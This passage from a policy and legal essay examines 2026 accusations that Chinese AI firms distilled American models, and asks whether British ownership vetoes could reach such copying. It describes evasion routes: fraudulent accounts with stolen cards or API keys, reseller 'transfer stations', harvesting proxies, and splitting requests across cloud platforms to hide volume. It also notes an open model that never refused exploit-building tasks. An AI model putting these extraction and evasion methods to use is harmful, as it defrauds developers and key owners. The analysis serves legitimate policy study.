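The agencies also argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. This doesn't follow, because a large number of queries shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much of their models' ability came from those answers.

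On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had asked for documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the programming tool Cursor, none of which is accused of distillation. They also consulted American AI developers, received classified briefings and used the September advisory. The classified material may be new evidence, but the public part of the finding relies heavily on the same accusers, so it should not count as separate confirmation of their claims.

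### How accusers identify a company

A developer that suspects unauthorised distillation must work out which accounts belong together, which company controls them, and what that company is doing with the model's answers.

CNAS divides the available clues into four kinds. The first is prompts, which may target the same skill repeatedly. The second is account details, including names, payment cards and keys. The third is network records, which contain the internet address that a request came from. The fourth is behaviour over time, which can reveal a coordinated group, for example when hundreds of accounts switch to a new model on the day of its release. Anthropic says it grouped DeepSeek's accounts by their synchronised requests, identical patterns and shared payment methods.

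Identifying the group behind the requests is harder. Anthropic says it used internet addresses, information attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. A match with a named employee is good evidence if it is genuine, but a match with a product plan is weaker because competitors often work on the same skills at the same time.

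Shared intermediaries make mistakes about which company sent a request more likely. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba moved to another, and some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic would have had to sort these requests individually, and it hasn't explained how it did so. An error could move millions of exchanges from one company's total to another's without changing the overall number.

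CNAS notes that three campaigns by different companies used similar methods, and suggests that they may have been coordinated. Buying access from the same few resellers could also explain the similarity, even if the companies had never spoken to each other. The security agencies have published no evidence for their statement that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns.

Records of requests can't show what happened after the answers left the server, which was the main weakness of OpenAI's case in 2025. Anthropic's September report also describes what the accused companies did with the answers. It says, for example, that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows this, but it probably learned it because the companies used Claude for programming, which required giving it access to their code. According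 to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. If Anthropic read the instructions and files from such work, it has much better evidence of training than a count of exchanges could provide.

Outsiders can check very little of this. In the same September report, Anthropic published the web domains and a network address behind a group of fake dating apps, which other companies can look up in their own records, but for the distillation cases it published totals and descriptions of methods. Moonshot's customers could check old Kimi answers for signs of Claude's style, but a Kimi model trained on Claude's answers might write like Claude anyway. An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's records could test the attribution, but only the accused companies can show what they trained on.

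Some support for the accusations comes from China itself. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also reports that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. CNAS argues that capable companies in a very competitive market would not spend so much effort on distillation unless it worked. These points make the general accusation more credible, but they can't confirm the total for any one company.

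### The replies

The accused companies have said little to journalists, though the Chinese government has replied at much greater length. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported the June accusation, and Moonshot did not answer a July request from CyberScoop before publication.

In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, released on 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no factual basis. It argued that Chinese models come out at nearly the same time as the leading American ones and are already ahead in some areas, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry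 flatly denied the practice while calling it widespread in both countries.

The ministry responded to the security agencies in September, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). This time it put more weight on the argument that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide. It accused the United States of "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security", called American developers' geographic restrictions unfair terms imposed by dominant companies, and threatened countermeasures. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

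The argument about release dates is partly right. A model released within weeks of a competitor's can have learned only a limited amount from it. But a company can collect answers from a competitor's previous model for months, and MiniMax's quick switch in February suggests that even a few weeks may be useful.

The ministry is right that American developers distil Chinese models, as Nvidia did for Nemotron. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks distillation is wrong in itself, but it doesn't answer the allegations about false identities, stolen payment cards and customers' private data, because nobody needs any of those to use a model that its developer has published. The ministry didn't address these allegations in either of its two statements.

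Critics also point to what the accusers stand to gain. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the Alibaba accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Anthropic is a competitor, supports export controls, and decides who may be a customer. Because it doesn't sell Claude in China, an engineer there who asks Claude to fix a bug breaks its rules even if no one trains on the answer.

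However, the accusations have a downside for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) observed in June that the dispute with Alibaba raised a question for Anthropic's expected public share sale: whether the company can defend its lead over competitors. A company preparing to sell shares has little reason to invent evidence that its main product is easy to copy. It has more reason to exaggerate how much copying has helped its competitors, which is also the part of its case that outsiders are least able to check.

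### Who deals with whom

These methods involve quite different commercial relationships, and in some the copying company never has any contact with the model's developer, but news reports tend to describe them all as attacks through fake accounts.

| Route | Whom the copying company deals with | Whom the developer appears to be serving |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customer | The developer | The copying company or its staff |
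| Fraudulent account | The developer, under a false identity | An invented person, or a real customer whose details someone stole |
| Reseller or proxy | The reseller | The reseller's account holders |
| Cloud platform or aggregator | The platform | The platform, or a customer of the platform |
| Purchased conversations | A seller of data | Whoever had the original conversation |
| Public outputs | Nobody, or the publisher | Whoever first obtained the outputs |

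A company can obtain outputs as a direct customer, with a valid contract that it breaks by training a competing model on them. The simplest version of the suspicion about DeepSeek in 2025 was that it had done this. A Chinese company cannot have a valid contract for Claude, because Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The security agencies also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscription usually has a flat monthly price, so heavy users pay much less per answer than they would through an API.

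When a company gets answers through a fraudulent account, the developer has agreed to serve the supposed account holder, but not that company. Anthropic describes accounts opened with disposable email addresses, false names and stolen cards. Some requests instead used stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer. The key's owner may then be billed for a competitor's training data.

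Many companies leave this work to resellers, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations". The copying company pays a reseller, which sends the requests through its own accounts, many of them fraudulent. Transfer stations also serve ordinary people in China who want to use Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic counted the accounts but didn't say how many belonged to resellers, so its totals don't show how often the accused companies committed the fraud themselves.

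Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that the shell company doesn't disclose its connection to MiniMax. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to harvest its users' conversations. That is plausible, but MiniMax may also have wanted to make money by selling access to American models in a country where people can't buy it directly.

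Cloud platforms are legitimate intermediaries. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service sends requests to Amazon, not Anthropic, and Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the developer. CNAS points out that a company could divide its requests for an OpenAI model among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each sees only some of them. Aggregators such as OpenRouter, which route requests to many developers' models, can also hide the customer from the developer. Customers have ordinary reasons to use these services, including convenience and having a backup when one provider fails.

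A company can also buy records of past conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. Other resellers do the same, often without their users' knowledge. The developer answered the original questions for someone else, possibly months earlier, so it has no suspicious request to block when the copying company buys the transcripts.

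Moonshot's alleged forwarding combines several of these relationships. Its customers paid for Kimi and supplied the questions, the proxy accounts obtained the answers from Claude, and Moonshot kept copies of some of the questions and answers. Neither the customers nor Anthropic had agreed to this.

A company can collect outputs that are already public without a supplier. These include chatbots' answers on web pages and datasets that researchers have released for training. A company can also train its model on the outputs of another company's copy. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on American outputs, others can freely distil from that model. If the first developer releases its weights, the others can do this without sending a request to the American company.

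## Whether copying from outputs is a transaction

Distillation, which lets a competitor gain part of a model's ability, often involves a transaction in the everyday sense of the word. A company that queries a model through an API has a contract with the developer or a reseller, and may pay a good deal of money under it. But ownership-based vetoes apply only to certain kinds of transaction, and distillation usually involves none of them.

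### Three meanings of "transaction"

In the broadest sense, a transaction is any contract, such as one for buying a month of API access. It can also mean a transfer of rights in an asset, as when a company sells a patent or licenses a program, or a change in who controls a company, as when an investor buys most of its shares.

Suppose a competitor buys a loaf from a famous bakery every morning and experiments until its own bread tastes the same. Each purchase is a contract, and the competitor owns each loaf it buys, but it gains no rights in the recipe and no say in running the bakery. A minister with the power to veto a sale of the bakery or its recipe could not have used it here, because neither was sold.

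Distilling a model through an API is much like buying bread and learning to imitate it. The customer pays for answers and may own them, depending on the terms. Unlike bakers, developers usually forbid customers to use what they buy to train competing models. Breaking that term may give the developer grounds to sue, but it doesn't transfer any rights in the model.

When the copying company buys access, it enters a contract, but the contract doesn't transfer rights in the model or change who controls the developer. Whether an ownership-based veto could still apply depends on its wording, which varies from one veto to another.

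### The Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems special shares

The British government holds special shares in Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for the Royal Navy's submarines, and in BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer. Each share has a face value of £1 and carries no vote. Rules in the companies' articles of association protect the government, and some of these rules apply without a decision by a minister.

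Both companies limit foreign shareholdings. Under Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022), no foreign person may have an interest in shares carrying 15% or more of the votes. If one does, the directors must order the holder to sell enough shares within 21 days to fall below that limit. If the holder doesn't comply, the directors must try to sell the shares themselves. A British company counts as foreign if foreigners make up at least a third of its board and hold more than 30% of its votes.

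BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) contain almost the same limit. A separate limit on all foreign holdings combined stood at 49.5% until the government agreed to drop it (BAE Systems, 2002). Unconnected foreign investors can therefore own most of BAE between them, provided none has more than 15% of the votes.

Rules like these do not affect distillation. If an AI developer adopted them, a Chinese company could still send the developer's model a hundred million requests without owning any shares in the developer.

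Rolls-Royce's special share also covers disposals of assets, which come closer to the problem. The directors need the government's written consent before the company or any of its subsidiaries disposes of the whole or a "material part" of either the nuclear submarine business or the group's assets. A part is material if it meets any of three conditions:

- its net asset value is at least 25% of the net asset value of the nuclear business or the group;
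- the price is at least 25% of that same net asset value;
- its average profits over the last three financial periods are at least 25% of those of the nuclear business or the group.

The company must add connected disposals together, so it can't avoid the rule by selling a factory one building at a time. It may move assets freely between its own subsidiaries.

If Article 18 applied to an AI developer, distillation would almost certainly not count as a disposal. The article restricts what the directors do, and they do nothing when a customer trains a model on answers it has saved. A government might argue that the disposal happened earlier, when the developer sold access to the model. The article doesn't mention licences or access, which leaves some room for this argument, but the sale would be far too small to count as a disposal.

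Suppose the developer has net assets of $20 billion, so that a disposal becomes material at $5 billion. The largest campaign Anthropic has alleged is Alibaba's, with about 151 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens per exchange and the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, these would have cost about $15 million, or 0.3% of the threshold. That total already includes every fraudulent account, so treating them all as one connected transaction would not increase it.

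This threshold might not protect even the weights. Companies often record assets they developed themselves at cost in their accounts, or leave them out. If the developer licensed its best model's weights to a foreign company for $1 billion, the deal could fall below the $5 billion threshold even if a licence counted as a disposal. The profits test would not work for a developer that loses money, because a quarter of a loss is not a meaningful threshold. Rolls-Royce's article suits a business whose value lies in factories, contracts and subsidiaries, which are hard to sell cheaply without anyone noticing.

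The article on BAE's special share has no comparable rule about disposals. It mainly stops the company from changing certain other articles, including the 15% limit and the citizenship requirements for directors, without the government's consent. A developer with a special share modelled on that article could probably sell its weights outright without the government's consent, as long as the sale didn't include shares.

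### Assets under the National Security and Investment Act

A special share binds one company, while Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets a minister intervene in deals across the economy, including many that neither special share would cover. This power applies when a "trigger event" takes place, meaning that someone gains control of a "qualifying entity", such as a company, or of a "qualifying asset".

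A buyer gains control of a company when its share of the stock or votes rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also gains control when it gets enough votes to pass or block resolutions, or becomes able to materially influence the company's policy.

The rules for assets are much broader. Under section 7, qualifying assets include "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value". The listed examples are trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms, formulae, designs, plans, drawings, specifications and software. A frontier model's weights would surely qualify, as valuable information if not as software. The asset must have a link to the United Kingdom, but using it to supply goods or services to people there is enough. An American developer's model could therefore be a qualifying asset if the developer sells access to British customers.

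Section 9 defines control of an asset. A person gains control by acquiring a right or interest in the asset, or in relation to it, and as a result becoming able to do at least one of two things:

- use the asset, or use it to a greater extent than before;
- direct or control how others use it, or do so to a greater extent than before.

This is a very weak meaning of "control". A builder who hires a digger for the weekend acquires a right to use it, and so gains control of it under section 9. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2021) confirm that any right or interest counts if it lets the holder use the asset or direct its use. The acquirer does not have to own the asset or keep others from using it.

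Section 11 makes an exception for individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, business or craft, so a homeowner who hires the same digger to make a pond doesn't gain control of the digger. The exception doesn't cover land or items on certain export-control lists.

A trigger event doesn't by itself stop a deal. According to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* policy statement, updated in May 2024, nobody has to report the acquisition of an asset, but the parties may do so if they want certainty. The minister can "call in" a deal for assessment if they reasonably suspect that it creates a national security risk, and can then approve it, impose conditions, block it or unwind it. The *Explanatory Notes* give the time limits for calling in a deal, which are normally five years after the event and six months after the minister becomes aware of it.

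The policy statement also describes the risks that might lead a minister to act, including acquisitions that would pass technology, know-how or expertise to someone who could use it against the country. The worry about distillation fits this description quite well. But the description concerns when the minister should use the power, and the power exists only if someone has acquired a right.

### The Manchester licence

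The first deal the government blocked under the Act was a technology licence that involved no company shares. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The licence would have let the company use the university's intellectual property to develop, test, manufacture, use and sell products.

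The university would have kept the technology, and the Chinese company would have gained no influence over the university. The government nevertheless decided that granting the licence was a trigger event under section 9. BEIS's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), issued by the business ministry of the time, explains that the technology had civilian and military applications and could be used to build capabilities that might threaten national security, and that the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the company. The order took effect on 20 July 2022 and prevented the acquisition.

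The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) notes that the deal didn't require notification, because the company was acquiring an asset. Somebody told the government about it voluntarily. Ministers are unlikely to learn of distillation campaigns that way.

The government relaxed the order slightly in January 2023 but kept the block on the licence. It clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and allowed the university to share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed, according to BEIS's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023). An order about know-how evidently has to cover conversations between people as well as agreements signed by companies.

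The Manchester case shows that a government can veto a licence even when ownership of the technology doesn't change. It doesn't settle whether a veto can also cover paying for a model's answers. The Manchester licence covered the technology itself and would have let the buyer make products with it, whereas an API customer never receives the model.

### Whether an API subscription could be a trigger event

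On a literal reading of section 9, a company that subscribes to an API may gain control of the model. The model is valuable information, and the contract gives the company a right to send requests to it. That right enables the company to use the model, even without having the weights.

Official guidance gives this reading some support. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities lists licences to use assets, whether commercial or not, among the assets that may qualify. In one example, a company takes a non-exclusive licence to intellectual property from a research project. The university can still use the property and license it to others, but the guidance treats the grant as an acquisition of control. API access is also non-exclusive, so it isn't outside the Act just because thousands of customers share the model.

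The exception for individuals who buy things for private use is a similar reason to think that section 9 covers everyday purchases, since Parliament would hardly have needed it otherwise. But the exception may be meant mainly for physical goods such as cars and tools, which weakens this argument.

The best argument on the other side is that an API customer buys a service. A hotel that sends its sheets to a laundry has a right to get clean sheets back. It benefits from the laundry's machines, but nobody would normally say that it had acquired a right in relation to them. Similarly, an API customer has a right only to the answers, while the developer runs the model, chooses the version and can change it overnight. In the university guidance, by contrast, the buyers acquire rights to use the intellectual property or equipment itself.

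The literal reading also has strange consequences, and a court might well doubt that Parliament intended them. Every British business that subscribed to a chatbot would gain control of a frontier model. It could do so again by moving to a plan with a higher usage limit, because section 9 covers a right to use an asset "to a greater extent". The roughly 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June could amount to 25,000 separate trigger events.

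But the Act already has consequences of this sort. Under section 9, a law firm that licenses a word processor probably gains control of it too. This causes little trouble because the firm doesn't have to notify anyone and no minister would suspect a threat to national security. Parliament seems to have accepted a very broad definition and relied on ministers to ignore nearly everything it covers. The number of trigger events is therefore a poor reason for reading section 9 narrowly. A better reason is that receiving a service differs from having a right to use an asset.

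In its March 2026 response to the consultation on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, the UK government announced plans to exclude the "use of licensed third-party AI systems" from the AI activities those regulations cover. Under the plan, buying a company that merely uses a commercial chatbot should not require approval. This doesn't settle whether copying from outputs is a transaction, because the regulations determine which companies a buyer must get approval to acquire and don't alter the test for assets in section 9. But the plan suggests that the government sees little danger in ordinary use, and that would probably influence which API contracts a minister chose to examine.

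The government also plans to focus the AI rules on companies that create or modify AI systems. A company that distils another's model uses one AI system to create another. If that company is for sale, creating the student model could bring it within the rules even if using the teacher model would not.

An ordinary API subscription is probably just outside what most people would expect the Act to cover, but the wording is broad enough for the government to argue that it is covered. The government would have a stronger case with a special contract, such as one that gave a foreign company a dedicated copy of the model on its own servers or the right to fine-tune it. Such a customer could alter the model or control how it runs, and section 9 specifically counts alteration and manipulation as kinds of use.

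Even if the government won the argument about subscriptions, it would often be too late to prevent the copying. The customer acquires its right when it opens an account, and may start saving answers the same day. The minister might learn of this only months later, from a report by the developer. An order could require the developer to close the account, but it could not retrieve the answers. An order against the copying company would be hard to enforce if that company had no business in Britain.

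A more basic limitation is that the Act applies only to someone who acquires a right. A thief who takes a model's weights can use them but has no legal right to do so, so the theft would not appear to be a trigger event, even though it is a worse loss than an API subscription. Working out a secret technique independently would not appear to be a trigger event either. Parliament wrote the Act to control deals and left theft and deception to other laws.

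### Six cases

The table applies these rules to six ways a model's abilities can reach another company. "Special share" means a share in the original model's developer that carries the same rules on shareholdings and disposals as the one in Rolls-Royce. The last column assumes that the asset or company has the necessary link to the United Kingdom.

| Case | Who deals with whom | Rights that pass | Special share | 2021 Act |
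|---|---|---|---|---|
| An API customer later trains on the answers | Customer and developer | Access to the model and limited use of its answers | Doesn't apply | Arguable when the customer gets access, but not when it trains |
| A contract permits the training | Customer and developer | Access, and permission to train on the answers | Applies only if a licence is a disposal and the deal is large enough | Probably applies |
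| Someone opens accounts by fraud | Developer and an invented or impersonated customer | At most, access that the developer can cancel | Doesn't apply | Doubtful |
| A company buys recorded conversations | Buyer and data seller | Whatever rights the seller has in the conversations | Doesn't apply | May apply to the conversations, but not to the model |
| The developer publishes its weights | Developer and anyone who accepts the licence | Permission to run and copy the model, and usually to modify it | Unclear | Wording applies, but a veto would be impractical |
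| A subsidiary distils its parent's model before its sale | Parent and subsidiary, then parent and buyer | Permission to train, then shares in the subsidiary | Applies to the sale if it is material, but not to the distillation | Applies to the sale |

Timing is the main difficulty with an ordinary API customer. The customer may have subscribed for an innocent reason, such as running a customer-service chatbot, and decided a year later to train a model on the saved answers. A government would want to stop the training, but the customer acquires no right at that point. It already has the answers and is using them in a way its contract forbids. A veto that depends on someone acquiring a right can apply only to the subscription, which was not suspicious at the time.

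A contract that permits training is much more like the Manchester licence. The developer knowingly lets another company use its technology to build a product, which their agreement would otherwise forbid. Section 9 would probably apply whether or not the model counts as the asset. The developer could argue that it has licensed only some text, but that text is itself valuable information, and the customer has acquired a right to exploit it.

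The parties might try to delay the problem by giving the customer an option to start training later. Under section 12, signing such an agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a trigger event is in progress or contemplation. That depends on all the circumstances, including how likely the customer is to use the option. If the customer had already rented the chips and hired the engineers, a minister would have good grounds to step in early.

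Rolls-Royce's rule would be less useful here, even if a licence counted as a disposal. A developer with net assets of $20 billion could charge $500 million for permission to distil its best model and stay far below the threshold.

Fraud makes the Act harder to apply, and most of the campaigns alleged in 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts. In English law, a contract obtained by deception usually stands until the deceived party cancels it, so a company that lies about its location may hold a valid right until then. If it impersonates a real person, there may be no contract at all. If it uses a stolen API key, the only contract is between the developer and the key's rightful owner. An honest foreign customer is therefore more likely to come within the Act than a dishonest one, which is the reverse of what a government would want.

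Recorded conversations are assets separate from the model. Section 7 lists databases, and a company that buys a collection of Claude's answers with permission to use them acquires a right in a database. Their link to the UK is harder to establish than the model's. Anthropic uses Claude to serve British customers, but a Chinese data seller may never have used its transcripts in connection with any activity or sale in Britain. If it hasn't, the transcripts are not a qualifying asset. A special share in Anthropic would not help, because neither Anthropic nor any of its subsidiaries is a party to the sale.

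Publishing the weights gives outsiders much more than distillation does, but it is hard to class as a disposal because the developer keeps the weights and receives no payment. If publication does count as a disposal, its materiality would depend on the value of the weights in the developer's accounts, or on the model's share of past profits, which would be zero for a new model. A government's special share might well cover the sale of an office building but not the release of the company's most valuable product.

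The 2021 Act would be hard to apply to a public release of the weights, even though every business that downloads them acquires a right to use them. The Act treats the person who gains control as the acquirer, and a public release may have thousands of acquirers whom nobody can name in advance. Blocking one would achieve nothing while the file was available to the rest, so a minister would need power over the decision to publish.

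Of the six cases, only the subsidiary clearly involves a transaction to which an ordinary ownership veto could apply. Suppose a developer lets a subsidiary distil its best model, then sells the subsidiary to a foreign company. The sale is a change of control, so the 2021 Act applies. If the subsidiary's activities in Britain are on the government's list, the buyer must also get approval in advance, and the sale is void without it.

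Rolls-Royce's rule would work less well. It exempts disposals within the group, so the government would have no say in the distillation. By the time of the sale, the subsidiary might own little besides some computers and the student model, and might record both at a low value in its accounts. The sale price would be a better guide to their value, because a buyer who knew how capable the model was would pay for it. For a developer with net assets of $20 billion, a $6 billion sale would be material but a $2 billion sale would not.

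Rolls-Royce's articles contain a safeguard against selling a nuclear subsidiary in pieces. If the company gives up control of such a subsidiary, the value of its whole interest counts towards the 25%, even if it keeps some of the shares. The articles have no equivalent for knowledge that a subsidiary acquired from its parent before the sale. A minister reviewing the sale of an AI subsidiary would see a small company with a small model. To find out what the buyer was getting, the minister would have to ask how the subsidiary had trained that model.

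## Whether copying defeats the purpose of an ownership veto

If a competitor can copy a model's abilities without triggering a veto, the veto may seem pointless. The argument has four premises:

1. An ownership-based veto applies only when ownership or rights change hands.
2. A model's outputs are enough to pass on important capabilities.
3. Collecting outputs changes neither ownership nor rights.
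4. A veto that capabilities can escape fails its purpose.

It follows that an ownership-based veto over an AI developer fails its purpose.

The first premise is true by definition, although Britain's 2021 Act counts a licence as a right. The second is true of particular skills when the student model is already strong, but no experiment has shown that everything a frontier model can do can be transferred this way. The third is true of most ways of collecting outputs, and the clearest exception is collecting them under a contract that permits the training.

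The fourth premise is the weak one, because it is true only if a veto's sole purpose is to stop abilities from spreading and incomplete protection is worthless. A country can ban the export of a famous painting and let tourists photograph it without thinking the ban has failed. Copying matters more for a model, because people value a model for what it does and a copy can do some of the same things. How much more depends on why the government wanted the veto.

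### Four purposes of a veto

One purpose of an ownership veto is to keep hostile owners out of the company's decisions. An owner with enough votes can replace the directors, drop the army as a customer or look through confidential records. A company that copies the model can do none of this. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the R Street Institute, describes how the French government spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. Together with a law that gave it double votes, this let the government block a resolution that Renault's board supported. The institute opposes government stakes in AI companies and uses the example to warn about governments, but a hostile investor could use votes in the same way. A limit on shareholdings would prevent that no matter how much of the model's ability had been copied.

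A second purpose is to deny rivals the technology, and copying undermines this purpose most. A government that blocks a sale because a foreign army might use the model gains little if the army can use a good copy. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, has reported on Chinese research into distillation for military use. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington group, finds documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties between the state and MiniMax or Moonshot.

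A government may also want any new owner to keep the company's safeguards or stated mission. Copying leaves the original model's safeguards in place, and a veto can still stop a buyer who would remove them. The veto therefore still works if the government only wanted this company to keep its promises, but not if it wanted to prevent anyone from having a dangerous skill without safeguards, because a single copy with the skill and no safeguards would defeat that aim.

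Capable models with weaker safeguards already exist, whatever their origin. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released with open weights in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests about computer security, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building software to exploit a weakness. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the test. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

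The two committees also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Nobody has shown that the model learned its hacking skills from an American one, so the attacks are better evidence about capable open-weight models than about copying. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models before release, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models.

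The last purpose is to keep jobs and profits at home. The U.S. Steel share is largely about jobs. In a memorandum, President Trump wrote that it lets the president make sure the company keeps its American plants running. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, lists the decisions the share can block, including moving the headquarters, transferring production or jobs abroad and closing certain plants. Fortune (2025) reports that the president used it to stop a shutdown at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, that employed 800 people. Copying the company's steel would not have given a competitor the power to close that plant.

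Profits are easier to lose to copying. In September 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on one index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). If cheap copies take a developer's customers, a veto over relocation won't bring them back, and jobs may be lost along with the profits. Wu distinguishes forms of public ownership that share out AI's economic gains from those that strengthen oversight. Copying reduces the gains available to share, but it doesn't reduce the say that a government director or veto holder has in the company.

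### What only an owner gets

A buyer of the whole company gets its weights, training code, computing power and unreleased models, and most of its staff if they choose to stay. Someone who copies the model through an API gets none of these.

A buyer who gets the weights has the original model, including abilities nobody thought to ask about, and can distil it far better than an outsider could.

The training code and the records of past experiments are useful for building the next model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu, which can study and query their American competitors' models, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. This suggests that a model's answers reveal little about which methods worked and which failed.

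The staff know many of these things too, but a veto protects that knowledge less well, because a competitor can hire researchers one at a time without buying the company. Computing power is harder to acquire in small pieces. Epoch AI says Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A foreign buyer of Anthropic might take over its chips and its contracts with data centres, although the data centres' owners and the authorities that control chip exports could object.

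Unreleased models are the clearest case, because outsiders can't train on answers they never receive. Some models stay private only briefly. A June 2026 executive order lets the US government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, according to Fortune (2026). Developers keep other models private for longer because they think them too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A few approved customers may still use such a model, and one of them could copy it, but the developer has far fewer accounts to watch.

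### A toy timeline

An example with invented numbers shows how much time a veto can gain. Suppose a developer releases Model A in month 0. It has also finished a better one, Model B, which it plans to release in month 3. A competitor needs two months to collect a model's answers and two more to train on them.

The competitor has a copy of Model A in month 4. It can't start collecting Model B's answers until month 3, so that copy is ready in month 7. If the competitor could buy the developer on the first day of month 0, it would have the weights of both models immediately. Blocking the sale therefore delays it by four months for Model A and seven for Model B. In general, if Model B stays private for *h* months, collection takes *c* months and training takes *t* months, the delays are

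Model A: *c* + *t*

Model B: *h* + *c* + *t*

The table varies the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Delay for Model A | Delay for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *h* = 3, *c* = 2, *t* = 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Training takes three months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Collection and training take two weeks each | 1 month | 4 months |
| The same, and the developer releases Model B after one month | 1 month | 2 months |
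| The same, and the developer releases Model B at once | 1 month | 1 month |
| Starting case, but the developer never releases Model B | 4 months | No copy from outputs |

The faster cases are plausible. At the pace of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-linked operators in June, a company could collect about 9 million exchanges in two weeks. Fine-tuning on a small set of answers can take less than an hour. Rebuilding much of a model takes longer, closer to the three months that Epoch AI uses as a rough figure for a new training run. A company can also start training before it has finished collecting exchanges.

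A real sale would not close on day one. If it took six months, the competitor in the starting case would have its copy of Model A two months before the sale gave it the original, and it would get Model B only one month earlier by buying than by copying. Copying can be quicker than a takeover for released models, so the main technical reason to block the sale is to protect whatever the developer has not released by the time the deal closes.

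The delay from a veto also depends on the competitor's own research. If the competitor could match Model A unaided in three months, blocking the sale would protect Model A's abilities for only three months, even if copying were impossible. A veto can't delay the competitor for longer than the quickest route to a similar model would take.

These figures treat a copy as equal to the original, which overstates what copying achieves. A copy that reaches 80% of the original's score in month 4 may be good enough for the competitor to sell as a cheap programming assistant, but far too weak for scientific research. The protection becomes negligible when copying takes weeks, the developer releases its models promptly, and the buyer wants only one or two skills that copy well.

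### How far rivals trail

Estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models give a rough idea of how long a real lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model became available for download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had done better. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

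scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this a backward-looking gap, because it measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level. Estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level is a separate, harder problem. On 3 December K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and nobody knows whether Moonshot will need 93 days to make up the difference.

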